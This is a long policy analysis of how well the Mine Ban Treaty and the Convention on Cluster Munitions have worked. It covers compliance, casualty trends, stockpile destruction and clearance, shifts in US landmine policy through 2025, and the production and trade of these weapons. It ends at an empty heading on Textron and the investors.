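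The first strong evidence that a member had used mines came from Yemen, which had ratified in 1998. By 2014 the Monitor's researchers thought the weight of the evidence pointed to government forces having laid mines there in 2011. Until then they had reported every year that no member's armed forces had ever been caught using mines. Cambodia may be another case. A mine expert based in Britain looked at pictures of the mines Thailand had found on the border and judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. He did not think floodwater could have cleaned old mines and neatly reburied them, as Cambodia's explanation required.

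Ukraine is the clearest case of a member breaching the landmine treaty. Its soldiers have shown themselves using anti-personnel mines in social media posts, though nobody outside the army knows how many they have laid. Ukrainian rockets also reportedly scattered PFM-1 mines, small mines that lie on the surface, in and around the city of Izium in 2022 while Russia occupied it. In June 2024 Ukraine told the other members that it was complying with the treaty and investigating possible use by its personnel. It made a similar statement a year later, before it declared its suspension of the treaty.

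A recent year without a confirmed violation is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because evidence from a war can take months or years to come out. Landmine Monitor (2022) found no evidence that any of the 164 members had broken the ban on use between mid-2021 and mid-October 2022. But the attacks around Izium took place in that period, and they broke the ban if Ukraine carried them out.

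### Armed groups and improvised mines

Armed groups cannot join the treaty, and their record is worse than that of either member or non-member states. They used mines in at least 27 countries between 1999 and 2014. They later used them in eight countries between late 2017 and October 2018, six between mid-2018 and October 2019, and 13 between mid-2024 and October 2025. Ten of those 13 countries belong to the treaty, so a government can comply with the ban and still have new mines laid on its territory.

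Some of that rise may come from how the Monitor handles thin evidence. Landmine Monitor (2020) could not confirm allegations from Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali, Niger and several other countries, because researchers often could not tell whether a casualty came from a new mine, an old one or some other device. The 2025 edition lists new use in those four countries, but it groups them with others in and around the Sahel and says poor access makes independent checks difficult.

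The casualty figures are clearer evidence that improvised mines are a large problem. These mines injured or killed 2,716 people in 2017, then a record, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2018). In 2024 they caused 2,077 casualties, still more than any other kind of device.

Armed groups can make these weapons without an arms industry, but some have built one. In 2018 the consultancy Conflict Armament Research found that the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, were mass-producing mines with standardised explosive charges, pressure plates and infrared sensors. Yemen's mine action centre reported that the Houthis had laid more than 300,000 mines between 2016 and 2018. That figure comes from the Houthis' opponents, who had a reason to give a high one, but even a fraction of it would exceed what most governments have laid since 1999.

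At least 70 armed groups have promised since 1997 to stop using anti-personnel mines. The effect of these promises is hard to judge because groups split, disband or become part of the state. The best-documented success is Colombia, where the FARC, then the country's largest guerrilla force, gave up its mines under a November 2016 peace agreement and surrendered its stockpile for destruction. This success is difficult to credit to the treaty because the FARC stopped using mines when it stopped fighting.

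### What the casualty count includes

The Monitor's annual total covers far more than the weapons that the Mine Ban Treaty forbids. It includes everyone recorded as killed or injured by:

- factory-made anti-personnel mines;
- improvised mines;
- mines meant for vehicles;
- unexploded or abandoned shells, grenades, rockets and bombs;
- submunitions left behind by cluster munitions.

For 2024, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) attributes 1,540 of the 6,279 recorded casualties to factory-made anti-personnel mines. Together with improvised anti-personnel mines, which the treaty also bans, they account for about 58% of the total. The true share may be higher, because investigators cannot always identify the device. The total excludes people hit during a cluster munition attack, whom a separate report covers.

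| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Nearly 10,000 |
| 2008 | Just over 5,000 |
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2020 | More than 7,000 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Army Technology, a trade publication, reported at the time that the 2013 casualty figure was the lowest since the count began in 1999 and almost a quarter below the 2012 figure. But by 2016 the annual total was the highest the Monitor had recorded since 1999. Europe Diplomatic Magazine (2021), citing that year's report, put the 2020 total a fifth higher than the 2019 total.

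From 1999 to the end of 2024 the Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties, including 47,904 deaths, according to the news site Common Dreams (2025). This is an average of nearly 6,400 a year over the treaty's lifetime. The 6,929 casualties in 2025 were somewhat above that average, and the low in 2013 was unusual.

Those casualties in 2025 included at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news agency story published by Teknisk Ukeblad. About 84% of the victims whose status was known were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children. Half of all the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty.

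Annual casualty totals can be a poor measure of the current use of these weapons. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025 because the fighting had largely stopped. After the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, many Syrians went home to fields and houses full of old mines and shells. When a government stops laying mines, casualties fall only slowly, and a peace agreement can increase them for a year or two.

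Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a closer measure of what the treaty was meant to prevent than the total count. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 and reached their highest level since 2011. This figure excludes casualties from improvised devices and unexploded shells, so neither can explain the rise.

### Stockpiles and cleared land

When the Mine Ban Treaty took effect, at least 124 states stockpiled anti-personnel mines. By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed all of theirs, more than 55 million mines in total. The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) gives estimates of 160 million mines in the world's arsenals before the treaty and about 50 million in 2019.

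Destruction by members accounts for only about half of that fall. Russia reported destroying about 10 million mines and China more than two million, though the treaty required neither to do so. That leaves over 40 million mines unexplained. Some may have gone in ways nobody reported, but part of the fall is probably a correction of early estimates that were too high.

The destruction of 55 million stockpiled mines is still the achievement easiest to trace to the treaty. Members had a fixed deadline and reported what they destroyed, and most had no other pressing reason to get rid of weapons that cost little to keep. It is much less clear how many lives this saved, because many of the mines would have sat in depots for decades and the governments most likely to lay mines kept theirs.

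Clearance is harder to measure because organisations count different things. Members reported releasing 1,114.82 square kilometres of suspect land in 2024, but 80% of this came from surveys without any digging, in which a team interviews residents, studies records and concludes that the land is safe. These surveys are useful because farmers avoid land they believe is mined, whether or not it is. Deminers physically clear much less. Mine Action Review, a research project of Norwegian People's Aid, reports that 162.88 square kilometres were cleared and 115,453 anti-personnel mines destroyed worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The newest Landmine Monitor gives a larger figure of 388.3 square kilometres in 22 member states. The two evidently define clearance differently, but both report a decline, of over 7% for Mine Action Review and 18% for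 the Monitor.

In 2025, 95% of the land cleared of mines was in member states, although they made up only a little over half of the 57 countries and areas with anti-personnel mines in 2024. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), 31 members finished clearing their land between the treaty taking effect and December 2025. Croatia is now also officially free of known mines, after nearly 30 years of work.

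The treaty deserves some credit for this clearance, since it requires members to clear mined land by a deadline and gives donors a list of countries to help. But Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the area cleared, and they would have wanted their land cleared even without a treaty. Funding doesn't depend on membership either. The United States, which has refused to join, was one of the three largest donors to mine action in 2024, alongside Germany and the European Union.

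The best evidence on the value of mine clearance comes from Mozambique, which was heavily mined when its civil war ended in 1992 and officially mine-free by 2015. The economists Giorgio Chiovelli, Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou studied its recovery in *Landmines and Spatial Development* (2018). They collected thousands of reports from demining organisations to establish where and when each area became safe. They then used satellite images of lights at night, as a substitute for local economic statistics, to see whether places became brighter after clearance.

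Clearing mines in Mozambique brought moderate economic gains on average. The gains were large where deminers had cleared transport routes, trading centres and populous areas, and weak in thinly populated countryside. The economists then estimated the effect on market access, or how easily people can trade with other places. A mined road cuts off villages that have no mines of their own, so clearing it helps them as well. With these indirect effects included, the benefit to the whole economy was substantial. Their simulations suggest that Mozambique would have gained considerably more if the many organisations involved had worked to a common plan and opened the main transport routes first.

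Night lights are a poor measure of farming, so the study may understate what clearance did for rural families. It also measures the value of demining, not the effect of the treaty, since demining in Mozambique began before the treaty existed. But it gives a reason to look beyond casualties, because a minefield that everyone avoids can keep a region poor without injuring anyone.

### The record on cluster munitions

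The members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have an even better record. No member is confirmed to have used the weapon since joining, and Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The United States alone held about four times as many in 2011.

Cluster munition use is spreading among states outside the convention. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. For the year before, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) listed Myanmar, Russia, Syria and Ukraine. Iran fired cluster munitions at Israel repeatedly in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, during the border conflict in which it accuses Cambodia of laying mines. Allegations against Israel, Pakistan, the Houthis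 and possibly the United States remain unconfirmed. Cluster munitions were also used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which belongs to the convention, but investigators could not determine which side was responsible.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. MAG (2026) reports an increase of nearly 240% over 2024, and Humanity & Inclusion describes the total as the second highest since the Monitor began recording. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, and leftover submunitions caused the other 117. There were 927 casualties in Ukraine. The real total is probably higher because many casualties go unreported, according to Human Rights Watch.

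Members of the convention can reduce only part of the harm by themselves. They can clear old submunitions, and in 2025 they released 15% more land than the year before, despite cuts in American aid. But remnants caused only about a ninth of the harm recorded that year. New attacks caused the rest, and every government confirmed to have carried one out was outside the convention.

The cluster convention's clean record does not show that it binds its members more tightly than the Mine Ban Treaty does. Ukraine uses both weapons in the same war, but only its mine use counts as a violation, because it joined the Mine Ban Treaty and not the cluster convention. No member of the cluster convention has had to fight off an invasion on the scale of Russia's, so nobody knows whether members would still comply during one.

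### What did the treaties cause?

The fall in casualties up to 2013 is weak evidence for the Mine Ban Treaty's effect, although it is the figure the treaty's supporters most like to cite. Long wars ended in those years, including Angola's in 2002 and Sri Lanka's in 2009, and casualties rose again as wars grew in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar. Membership rose from 71 ratifications in March 1999 to 161 in 2014, then hardly changed over the next decade while casualties doubled. If membership did not keep casualties down after 2013, the end of wars and the work of deminers probably explain much of the earlier fall.

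Changes in recording make the trend even less certain. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) gave 745 casualties in Myanmar for the previous year. By November the figure was 1,891. The 1,146 people added, about a sixth of the world total, had all been killed or injured that previous year but had not been counted by June. Ukraine's preliminary figure was 275, which almost certainly leaves out most wounded soldiers, given how many mines lie along the front. If researchers have become better at finding victims since 1999, the early counts missed more people, and the real fall to 2013 was steeper than the recorded one. Better counting would also explain part of the later rise, but not all of it, because the rise is too large and too concentrated in countries at war.

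Some governments might have given up mines without a treaty because they no longer found them useful. Raymond Johansen, the head of Norwegian People's Aid, wrote in an e-mail to the news agency NTB, published by Teknisk Ukeblad, that anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern warfare. He meant this as a reason to keep the ban, but if he is right, the ban deserves less credit for the decline in use. The war in Ukraine suggests he is only partly right, since both armies have gone back to using mines. Drones can now drop them too, which makes it easier to mine an area from a distance.

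Self-selection is the hardest objection to answer. Governments chose when to join, and many former users joined when they no longer needed mines. Eritrea joined in 2001, a year after its war with Ethiopia ended, and Ethiopia followed in 2004. Sri Lanka joined in 2017, eight years after its civil war. Their use of mines would have dropped at about that time even if they had not joined. Downs and his colleagues identified this problem in records of high compliance.

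A fairer test is what former users did when they went to war again after joining the treaty. Afghanistan's government fought the Taliban until 2021, and Ethiopia fought a civil war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. The Monitor did not confirm mine use by either government, even though both had been on its list in 1999. This is evidence of restraint, but the Monitor does not send researchers into war zones, and Tigray was closed to most outsiders for much of the fighting. An army fighting insurgents also needs minefields less than one defending a long front.

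Fifteen governments were using mines at the start and between one and five in most later years, so even a careful statistical study would have few cases to work with. Comparing similar governments in similar wars, some inside the treaty and some outside, would be better than counting members, but wars are rarely similar enough. The treaty most likely affected governments that had some use for mines but could manage without them. For those governments, a legal promise, an annual report and the prospect of exposure were probably enough to keep them from using mines. Ukraine had much more to lose by giving up mines, and the treaty did not stop it from using them.

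## Does stigma restrain governments that never joined?

Supporters of the bans argue that a treaty stigmatizes a weapon, so that anyone who uses, makes or sells it suffers political and reputational damage, including governments that never joined. The United States is the best test of this claim because it has stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, fought several wars since 1997, and changed its mine policy often enough to give some idea of what influences it. American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Most of that restraint probably has other causes, but stigma seems to have influenced what presidents promised and which mines they kept.

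### How a ban could reach non-members

The political scientist Richard Price gave an early account of the mechanism in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Armies had long treated mines as ordinary equipment. Campaigners compared them to poison gas and appealed to the old rule of war that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants. Price called this grafting, because it attached a new prohibition to ones that governments already accepted.

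Governments then had to explain why they needed mines at all, which few people had ever asked them to do. Price thought this reversal of the burden of proof was a large part of the campaign's success. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross made the need for mines harder to justify with a study of 26 conflicts, which found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome of any of them.

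A treaty gives allied governments that have joined it, and legislators and voters at home, a written rule to cite when they object to a weapon. Military planners who expect these objections have a reason to look for another weapon that does the same job, and finding one makes the old weapon easier to give up. The US Army's Spider system came out of such a search. A soldier monitors a set of small charges and decides when to fire them, so the Mine Ban Treaty would allow the system. An early design also had a mode in which victims could set off the charges, but the Army bought the system without that mode.

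A government can still give its reasons, ignore the criticism and keep its mines. Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* tries to explain why the United States did not simply do that. Bower argues that American officials trapped themselves by agreeing that mines were a humanitarian problem. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians could then measure each later policy against that admission, and successive administrations made some concessions to quiet them. In 1994, for example, Clinton told the UN General Assembly that the world should eventually eliminate anti-personnel mines, which made his refusal to sign the ban three years later much more awkward.

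Bower set out to explain why the Obama administration accepted almost the whole ban in 2014, and his argument fits that decision well but later events less well. The Trump administration dropped Obama's policy in 2020, the year Bower's article appeared, and a president who never made the earlier promises has little reason to feel trapped by them.

Bower had also written a book comparing the Mine Ban Treaty with the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. According to E-International Relations' *Review*, the book challenges scholars who assume that the great powers decide whether a global rule succeeds. The two treaties show that a rule can spread widely without those powers, but it is harder to establish how much the rule changes the powers' own behavior.

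Some opponents of mines doubt that the Pentagon ever weighed military need against shame. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argued that the military kept its mines because it did not want to give up a weapon under outside pressure. It quoted the writer Mark Perry: "Landmines were never important to the military — until NGOs tried to ban them." The article is an opinion piece and offers little evidence of what generals were thinking. But if Perry was right, a campaign can make an army keep a weapon it would otherwise have retired.

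### American mine policy since the 1990s

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counted seven separate US landmine policies between 1996 and late 2024. The main changes, including the one made since then, were these:

| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | No persistent mines except in Korea and for training; non-persistent mines stay until an international ban |
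| 2004 | Bush | No plan to join the treaty; no persistent mines anywhere after 2010; non-persistent mines allowed worldwide |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside Korea; no production or purchases; work towards joining |
| 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines allowed worldwide |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside Korea; no production or purchases |
| 2025 | Trump | Non-persistent mines allowed worldwide |

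Since 2004, US landmine policy has mostly followed the party in the White House. Democratic presidents have limited the use of mines to Korea, and Republican presidents have lifted that limit. Biden broke this pattern in November 2024 when he decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, against his own 2022 policy. Every president since Bush has kept his rule against using persistent mines.

Stigma is easiest to see in a small episode from November 2009. A State Department spokesman announced that the Obama administration had finished reviewing the Bush landmine policy and would keep it. Senator Patrick Leahy, the main opponent of mines in Congress, and the campaign both protested, and the department soon said the review was still going on. The review ended with the 2014 policy.

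Even then, the Pentagon saw mines as useful. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 2014 policy but called mines "a valuable tool". The officers wanted to keep what they had until a reliable substitute was available. The administration also ordered a modelling study to address their worries about a North Korean invasion. The Korean exception applied only to a future war, because the United States had already handed its mines in the demilitarised zone to South Korea.

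In 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper let regional commanders decide when to use mines. On an official question-and-answer page, his department, now the Department of War, called mines a "force multiplier" that could delay a larger enemy and keep it from outflanking American troops. It also denied that the change was related to tensions with Iran.

Officials defended the change mainly on safety. According to The Washington Times (2020), they put the chance of a mine staying active past its set time at 6 in a million. That figure comes from the organisation that wants to use the mines. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes the weapon, cites a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that self-destructing mines used in the 1991 Gulf War failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon reported. The Stimson Center adds that the remaining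 mines date from 1997 or earlier, so nobody can be sure how reliable they still are.

### The memorandum of December 2025

Pete Hegseth signed the current policy on 2 December 2025, but the Department of War (2025) did not announce it. The public learned of it later that month from a Washington Post report, which the Daily Herald also ran as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. FCNL dates the change to 19 December.

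The memorandum tells officials to review the policy and attaches interim rules for the meantime. Under those rules:

- American forces may use non-persistent mines anywhere in the world.
- Regional commanders may authorise them in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and inform the secretary afterwards.
- Every mine, including those that soldiers lay by hand, must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it.
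- Forces may not use persistent mines, though they may keep a small number for training deminers.
- The services may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

The last rule matters because the United States has a stockpile of about three million anti-personnel mines, according to FCNL. Obama had promised to destroy any not needed to defend South Korea.

Much of this restores the 2020 policy. Hegseth even reused Esper's sentence expressing confidence that commanders "can properly determine" when mines are appropriate. He also kept a good deal of humanitarian language. Under the interim rules, the services are to look for mines and alternatives that would endanger civilians less, including systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. This is some evidence for Price's view that mines now need justifying. Even in a memorandum written for generals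 and officials, Hegseth argued that non-persistent mines deal adequately with the humanitarian risk. But he may only have been following his lawyers, who had to make the policy consistent with Amended Protocol II.

The refusal to use persistent mines may not be permanent. Hegseth listed five things he expected from the new policy, including no geographic limits and authority for commanders, but he did not list a ban on persistent mines. Officials had 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a policy, but Hegseth set no deadline for issuing one. No final policy appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the interim rules presumably still apply.

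Critics objected as they had in 2009. In Amnesty International USA's *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025), Ben Linden, one of its advocacy directors, called the change "a major setback for the protection of civilians". Unlike the administration that the same criticism had swayed in 2009, this one did not care to look cooperative, and it did not reopen the question, at least in public.

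### The same pattern with cluster munitions

Robert Gates issued the Pentagon's 2008 policy on cluster munitions within weeks of the Dublin conference. It required American forces, after 2018, to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The timing suggests that the new convention had some influence, although the Pentagon had already set a similar target in 2001 for future purchases.

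Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline on 30 November 2017, 13 months before it was due. The Pentagon did not have enough safer replacements and was worried about a war in Korea. Commanders could keep using the existing stock until replacements arrived, with no date set for that. Clinton's promise to do without mines by 2006 had failed for the same reason. In both cases stigma was strong enough to make the US government set a distant deadline, but the government did not keep to it when replacements were late.

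American use of cluster munitions fell sharply. US forces dropped more than 1,200 cluster bombs in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002 and used nearly 11,000 cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The only well-documented American cluster-munition attack between then and 2026 was a missile strike in Yemen in December 2009 that killed about 40 civilians. The United States did not acknowledge the strike, but the weapon was probably not the main reason, since the strike was part of a secret campaign against al-Qaeda.

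### Other reasons for American restraint

At least three other explanations could account for the same record, and each predicts something different about when restraint should begin and end.

| Explanation | Restraint should begin | Restraint should end |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | With the campaign of the 1990s, and grow as allies join | When leaders no longer mind the criticism |
| Mines lost their military value | When armies find something better, treaty or no treaty | When a war shows that mines work |
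| Other legal duties | When the United States accepted Amended Protocol II in 1999 | When it leaves the protocol |
| No war called for mines | When American forces stop having to defend ground | When they must hold a long front |

Legal duties explain American restraint the least. American forces had stopped using anti-personnel mines well before 1999, and the protocol would have let them start again. Every president since Bush has given up persistent mines, though the protocol allows them in marked and guarded fields. The Department of War says its 30-day limit for all mines is stricter in some respects than the protocol requires.

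Loss of military value explains their restraint much better. In 2002, the Government Accountability Office reviewed the Gulf War and found no evidence that American mines had killed or injured any Iraqi soldiers. Some commanders had been reluctant to use mines at all, for fear of slowing or hurting their own troops. Of the 117,634 mines the auditors counted, about 28,000 were anti-personnel and the rest were anti-tank. FCNL describes them all as anti-personnel, so it overstates how much the army relied on anti-personnel mines even then.

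A fast-moving army has especially little use for mines that stay live for decades, since it may have to cross the same ground next month. This could explain why the rule against these persistent mines is the one rule that no president has reversed. Giving them up was popular abroad and took away almost nothing the Pentagon needed.

A large part of American restraint is also explained by the country's wars, which gave it little need for mines. In Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States attacked weaker opponents, controlled the air and had no long front to defend. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that American forces used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. That incident involved a single munition. The same forces dropped thousands of cluster munitions in those years, before any treaty banned them.

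By then, American allies had outlawed landmines but not cluster bombs, and the United States used only cluster bombs on any scale. This is the best evidence in the American record that stigma had an effect, because the same army had both weapons available in the same wars. However, cluster bombs help an attacker and minefields mostly help a defender, so an army with no concern for its reputation might have made the same choice.

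The reversals do not settle the question either. The first Trump administration brought back mines in 2020, when the United States was not fighting a war that called for them and Russia's minefields in Ukraine had not yet shown how well mines could stop an offensive. The change of president explains that timing, while military value and the lack of a war do not. Biden's 2024 shipment and the 2025 memorandum both came after the war in Ukraine had made mines look useful again.

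The war with Iran is a more recent test. FCNL cites weapons experts who reported in March 2026 that the United States had scattered anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz, its first major use of such mines since 1991. The reports suggest that American forces left out the anti-personnel mines that Clinton had insisted on keeping with such weapons. If so, they had permission to use them and decided not to. But they may have seen no need for them in a raid far behind the front, where nobody was likely to clear the minefield quickly.

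So most of the American non-use of mines since 1991 would probably have happened without the Mine Ban Treaty. Stigma has mainly influenced policy statements and debate. It accounts for the promises of 2014 and 2022, some of the interest in substitutes, and the care with which even supporters of mines now describe their safeguards. Such promises are easy to make when an army does not expect to need the weapon, and the next president can withdraw them with a signature. They still have some value, because a commander who needs permission from Washington will use fewer mines than one who can decide alone.

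Public opinion probably does not constrain presidents very tightly. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested American attitudes to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the major powers have not joined either. Most people in their survey experiment supported the treaty, but support fell when they read the US government's arguments against it or learned that other people opposed it. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% approved. So a president who said that mines would save American troops could probably win public support for using them.

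### Votes and denials by other holdouts

Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty. The resolution isn't binding, so a vote mostly shows how a government wants to appear. China has voted in favour for years while keeping its mines. India abstains. Russia used to abstain too, but in 2023 it voted against. By then it had been laying mines in Ukraine for well over a year, so its vote changed only after its behaviour did. Russia opposed the convention on cluster munitions from the first resolution in 2015, when it and Zimbabwe were the only states to vote against.

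Yet Russia has also denied using cluster munitions, even though it calls them lawful. In December 2015 its defence ministry said its aircraft in Syria did not use them. Six months later the state broadcaster RT showed one mounted on a Russian jet at the Syrian base, then cut the shot from the online version and restored it after people noticed. In July 2023 Vladimir Putin said Russia had not yet used cluster munitions in Ukraine and that their use should count as a crime. Researchers had been documenting Russian cluster attacks there since the first day of the invasion.

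A leader who felt no stigma would have no reason to lie about this. But the lie protected only Russia's reputation, and the attacks continued. With mines, denial can make things worse for civilians, because an army that claims to have laid none cannot publish maps of its minefields or put up warning signs without contradicting itself.

Saudi Arabia made a small concession. In December 2016, after months of denials, the coalition it led in Yemen admitted using British-made cluster bombs and promised to stop using that type. Britain, a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions and an important arms supplier to the Saudis, had pressed them about the weapons. The promise did not cover other types, and researchers soon found remains of Brazilian-made cluster rockets from new attacks.

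Mine clearance by non-members is weak evidence that the treaty influences them. The legal scholar Stuart Casey-Maslen wrote some years ago that China, Nepal and the United States had cleared most or all of the mines on land they controlled, and he took this as a sign of the treaty's wider influence. But governments have good reasons to clear their own territory whatever other countries think, and clearing old mines does not stop an army from laying new ones.

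### Armed groups that signed a pledge

Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has offered rebel movements their own pledge, the Deed of Commitment against anti-personnel mines, and more than 50 groups have signed it. Signatories give up any device that a person can set off by accident, including improvised devices and anti-vehicle mines that a footstep can set off. They also agree to let Geneva Call visit and check that they are complying.

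In one respect these groups have accepted more scrutiny than governments have. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel army in the southern Philippines, let Geneva Call investigate accusations of mine-laying in 2002 and again in 2009. The members of the Mine Ban Treaty have never sent an expert mission to a fellow member state.

The pledge may also have helped a government join the Mine Ban Treaty. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed the pledge in 2001, during a civil war, and Sudan ratified the treaty two years later. The government had many reasons to ratify, but renouncing mines was probably easier once its enemy had done so.

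The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. Its opponent, Morocco, has never joined the treaty. But a ceasefire had been in place since 1991, so Polisario, like many governments, gave up its mines while it was not fighting.

Groups that sign usually want foreign governments to treat them as future rulers, and some already run schools and courts in the territory they hold. They have a reputation to protect, and villagers complain to them when mines kill livestock. The Islamic State did not want that recognition, and its fighters left thousands of improvised mines in Mosul and Raqqa.

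## What happened to production, trade and military alliances?

Most of the countries that stopped making landmines and cluster munitions did so as members of the treaties. Even governments that kept making anti-personnel mines for their own armies stopped selling them abroad. For 25 years, researchers could not prove that any state had supplied these mines to another, until the United States sent some to Ukraine in November 2024. Cluster munitions bound for Ukraine have crossed at least one country that bans them.

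### Who still makes the weapons

Just over 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time. Thirty-six stopped and joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and four stopped without joining (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The other 12 were still on the list of producers that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published in late 2025: Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, South Korea, Vietnam, Singapore, Myanmar, Iran, Cuba and Armenia.

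Far fewer than 12 countries have working production lines. A country can stay on the list of producers until its government commits to never making mines again, even if its factories closed long ago. Singapore's only known manufacturer, ST Engineering, said in 2015 that it had left the business, but the country is still listed.

| | Anti-personnel mines (2025 list) | Cluster munitions (2026 list) |
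|---|---|---|
| Have ever made them | Just over 50 | About 35 |
| Still make them or reserve the right | 12 | 18 |
| Signs of current activity | 4: India, Myanmar, Russia, South Korea | 9: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia, South Korea |

The four active mine producers are doing quite different things. Russia is developing new models and adapting old ones for drones. India's army received the first of 700,000 new Nipun mines at the end of 2021, but government tenders from late 2024 and early 2025 included no orders for parts that would suggest further production. South Korea's last known mine production was in 2011. It probably counts as active because a company there is developing an artillery-delivered mine, with mass production planned for 2030 and 2031.

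Landmine Monitor also named 12 producers in 2021, but that list included the United States and not Armenia. The Monitor has removed the United States twice, in 2014 and 2022, and put it back in 2020, each time after a president changed the policy. The 2025 list came out before Hegseth's memorandum that December and before Finland and Poland completed their withdrawal from the treaty. Both countries plan to make anti-personnel mines, millions of them according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), so the number of producers will probably rise.

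Ukraine is not on the list of mine producers, and its government says that nobody makes anti-personnel mines there. Ukrainian groups have posted evidence to the contrary. One group, which says it takes requests directly from the military, appears to have mass-produced mines since at least January 2025. Another raised money for parts to 3D-print 10,000 mines that drones would drop, and said the mines would have no self-destruct mechanism. These groups were asking for donations, so they may have exaggerated. But if volunteers can print mines by the thousand, a count of arms factories misses part of the production.

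Production of cluster munitions has declined less. Eighteen countries, about half of those that ever made them, still do or reserve the right to, and all 18 are outside the convention. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reported signs of new production in four countries. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the next edition, put the figure at nine. Some of that increase may come from better evidence. The Monitor added Ukraine to the list of 18, for example, after re-examining a missile test from 2019. But the nine include Poland and Romania, which are both close to the war, and rearmament is a more likely explanation for them.

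### Why the mine trade stopped

The United States exported more than five million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. In October 1992 it suspended these exports for a year, as Senator Leahy had proposed, and Congress repeatedly extended the moratorium. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called on other exporters to do the same. China, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore and South Korea adopted formal moratoria, although none of them has joined the treaty. Cuba and Vietnam declared that they had stopped exporting.

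Supporters of the treaty tend to give it too much credit for the decline in landmine transfers. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the "virtual end to transfers" among the treaty's effects. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines credits both its own movement and the treaty's stigma, but it also says trade had largely stopped by the mid-1990s. The treaty cannot have caused that, because it was signed in December 1997, but the earlier campaign for a ban could have. The campaign probably did influence the American moratorium and some of those that followed.

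The treaty helped make the halt last. A government can lift a moratorium whenever it likes, but exporters still need buyers. By 2014 most governments had joined the treaty and could no longer legally buy mines, except in small numbers for training. Several of the others made their own. A manufacturer considering exports therefore had few possible customers, and selling to them would have brought bad publicity.

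Exporters also gave up very little. By common estimates in the 1990s, a simple mine cost between $3 and $30, so even a large order earned less than the sale of one fighter aircraft. A moratorium on exports did not affect the exporter's own minefields or stockpile. Russia and China could accept it without changing their defence plans, which helps to explain why they stopped selling mines but refused to give up their own.

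Iran is the main exception. It says it ended exports in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later cleared many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. Israel also found Iranian mines in a shipment it seized off Gaza in January 2002. In August 2025 the Iranian defence ministry's export centre was still advertising two types of mine.

Other sales may have gone undetected, since a secret delivery between two governments is hard to prove. In 2020 India announced that it would end imports of anti-personnel mines and make more at home, which suggests that its army had at least expected to buy some abroad. The decision also shows the limit of a trade ban, since a country with an arms industry can make what it cannot import. The mines that armed groups improvise never depended much on the legal trade.

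Cluster munitions never had a comparable series of moratoria. At least 15 countries have supplied more than 50 types to at least 60 others. Researchers know of no member that has broken the convention's ban on transfers since it took effect in 2010, but the market outside the convention is larger and richer than the one for mines. The main restriction on a major exporter has been a US law that, since the end of 2007, has barred exports of cluster munitions if more than 1% of their submunitions fail to explode.

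### Textron and the investors

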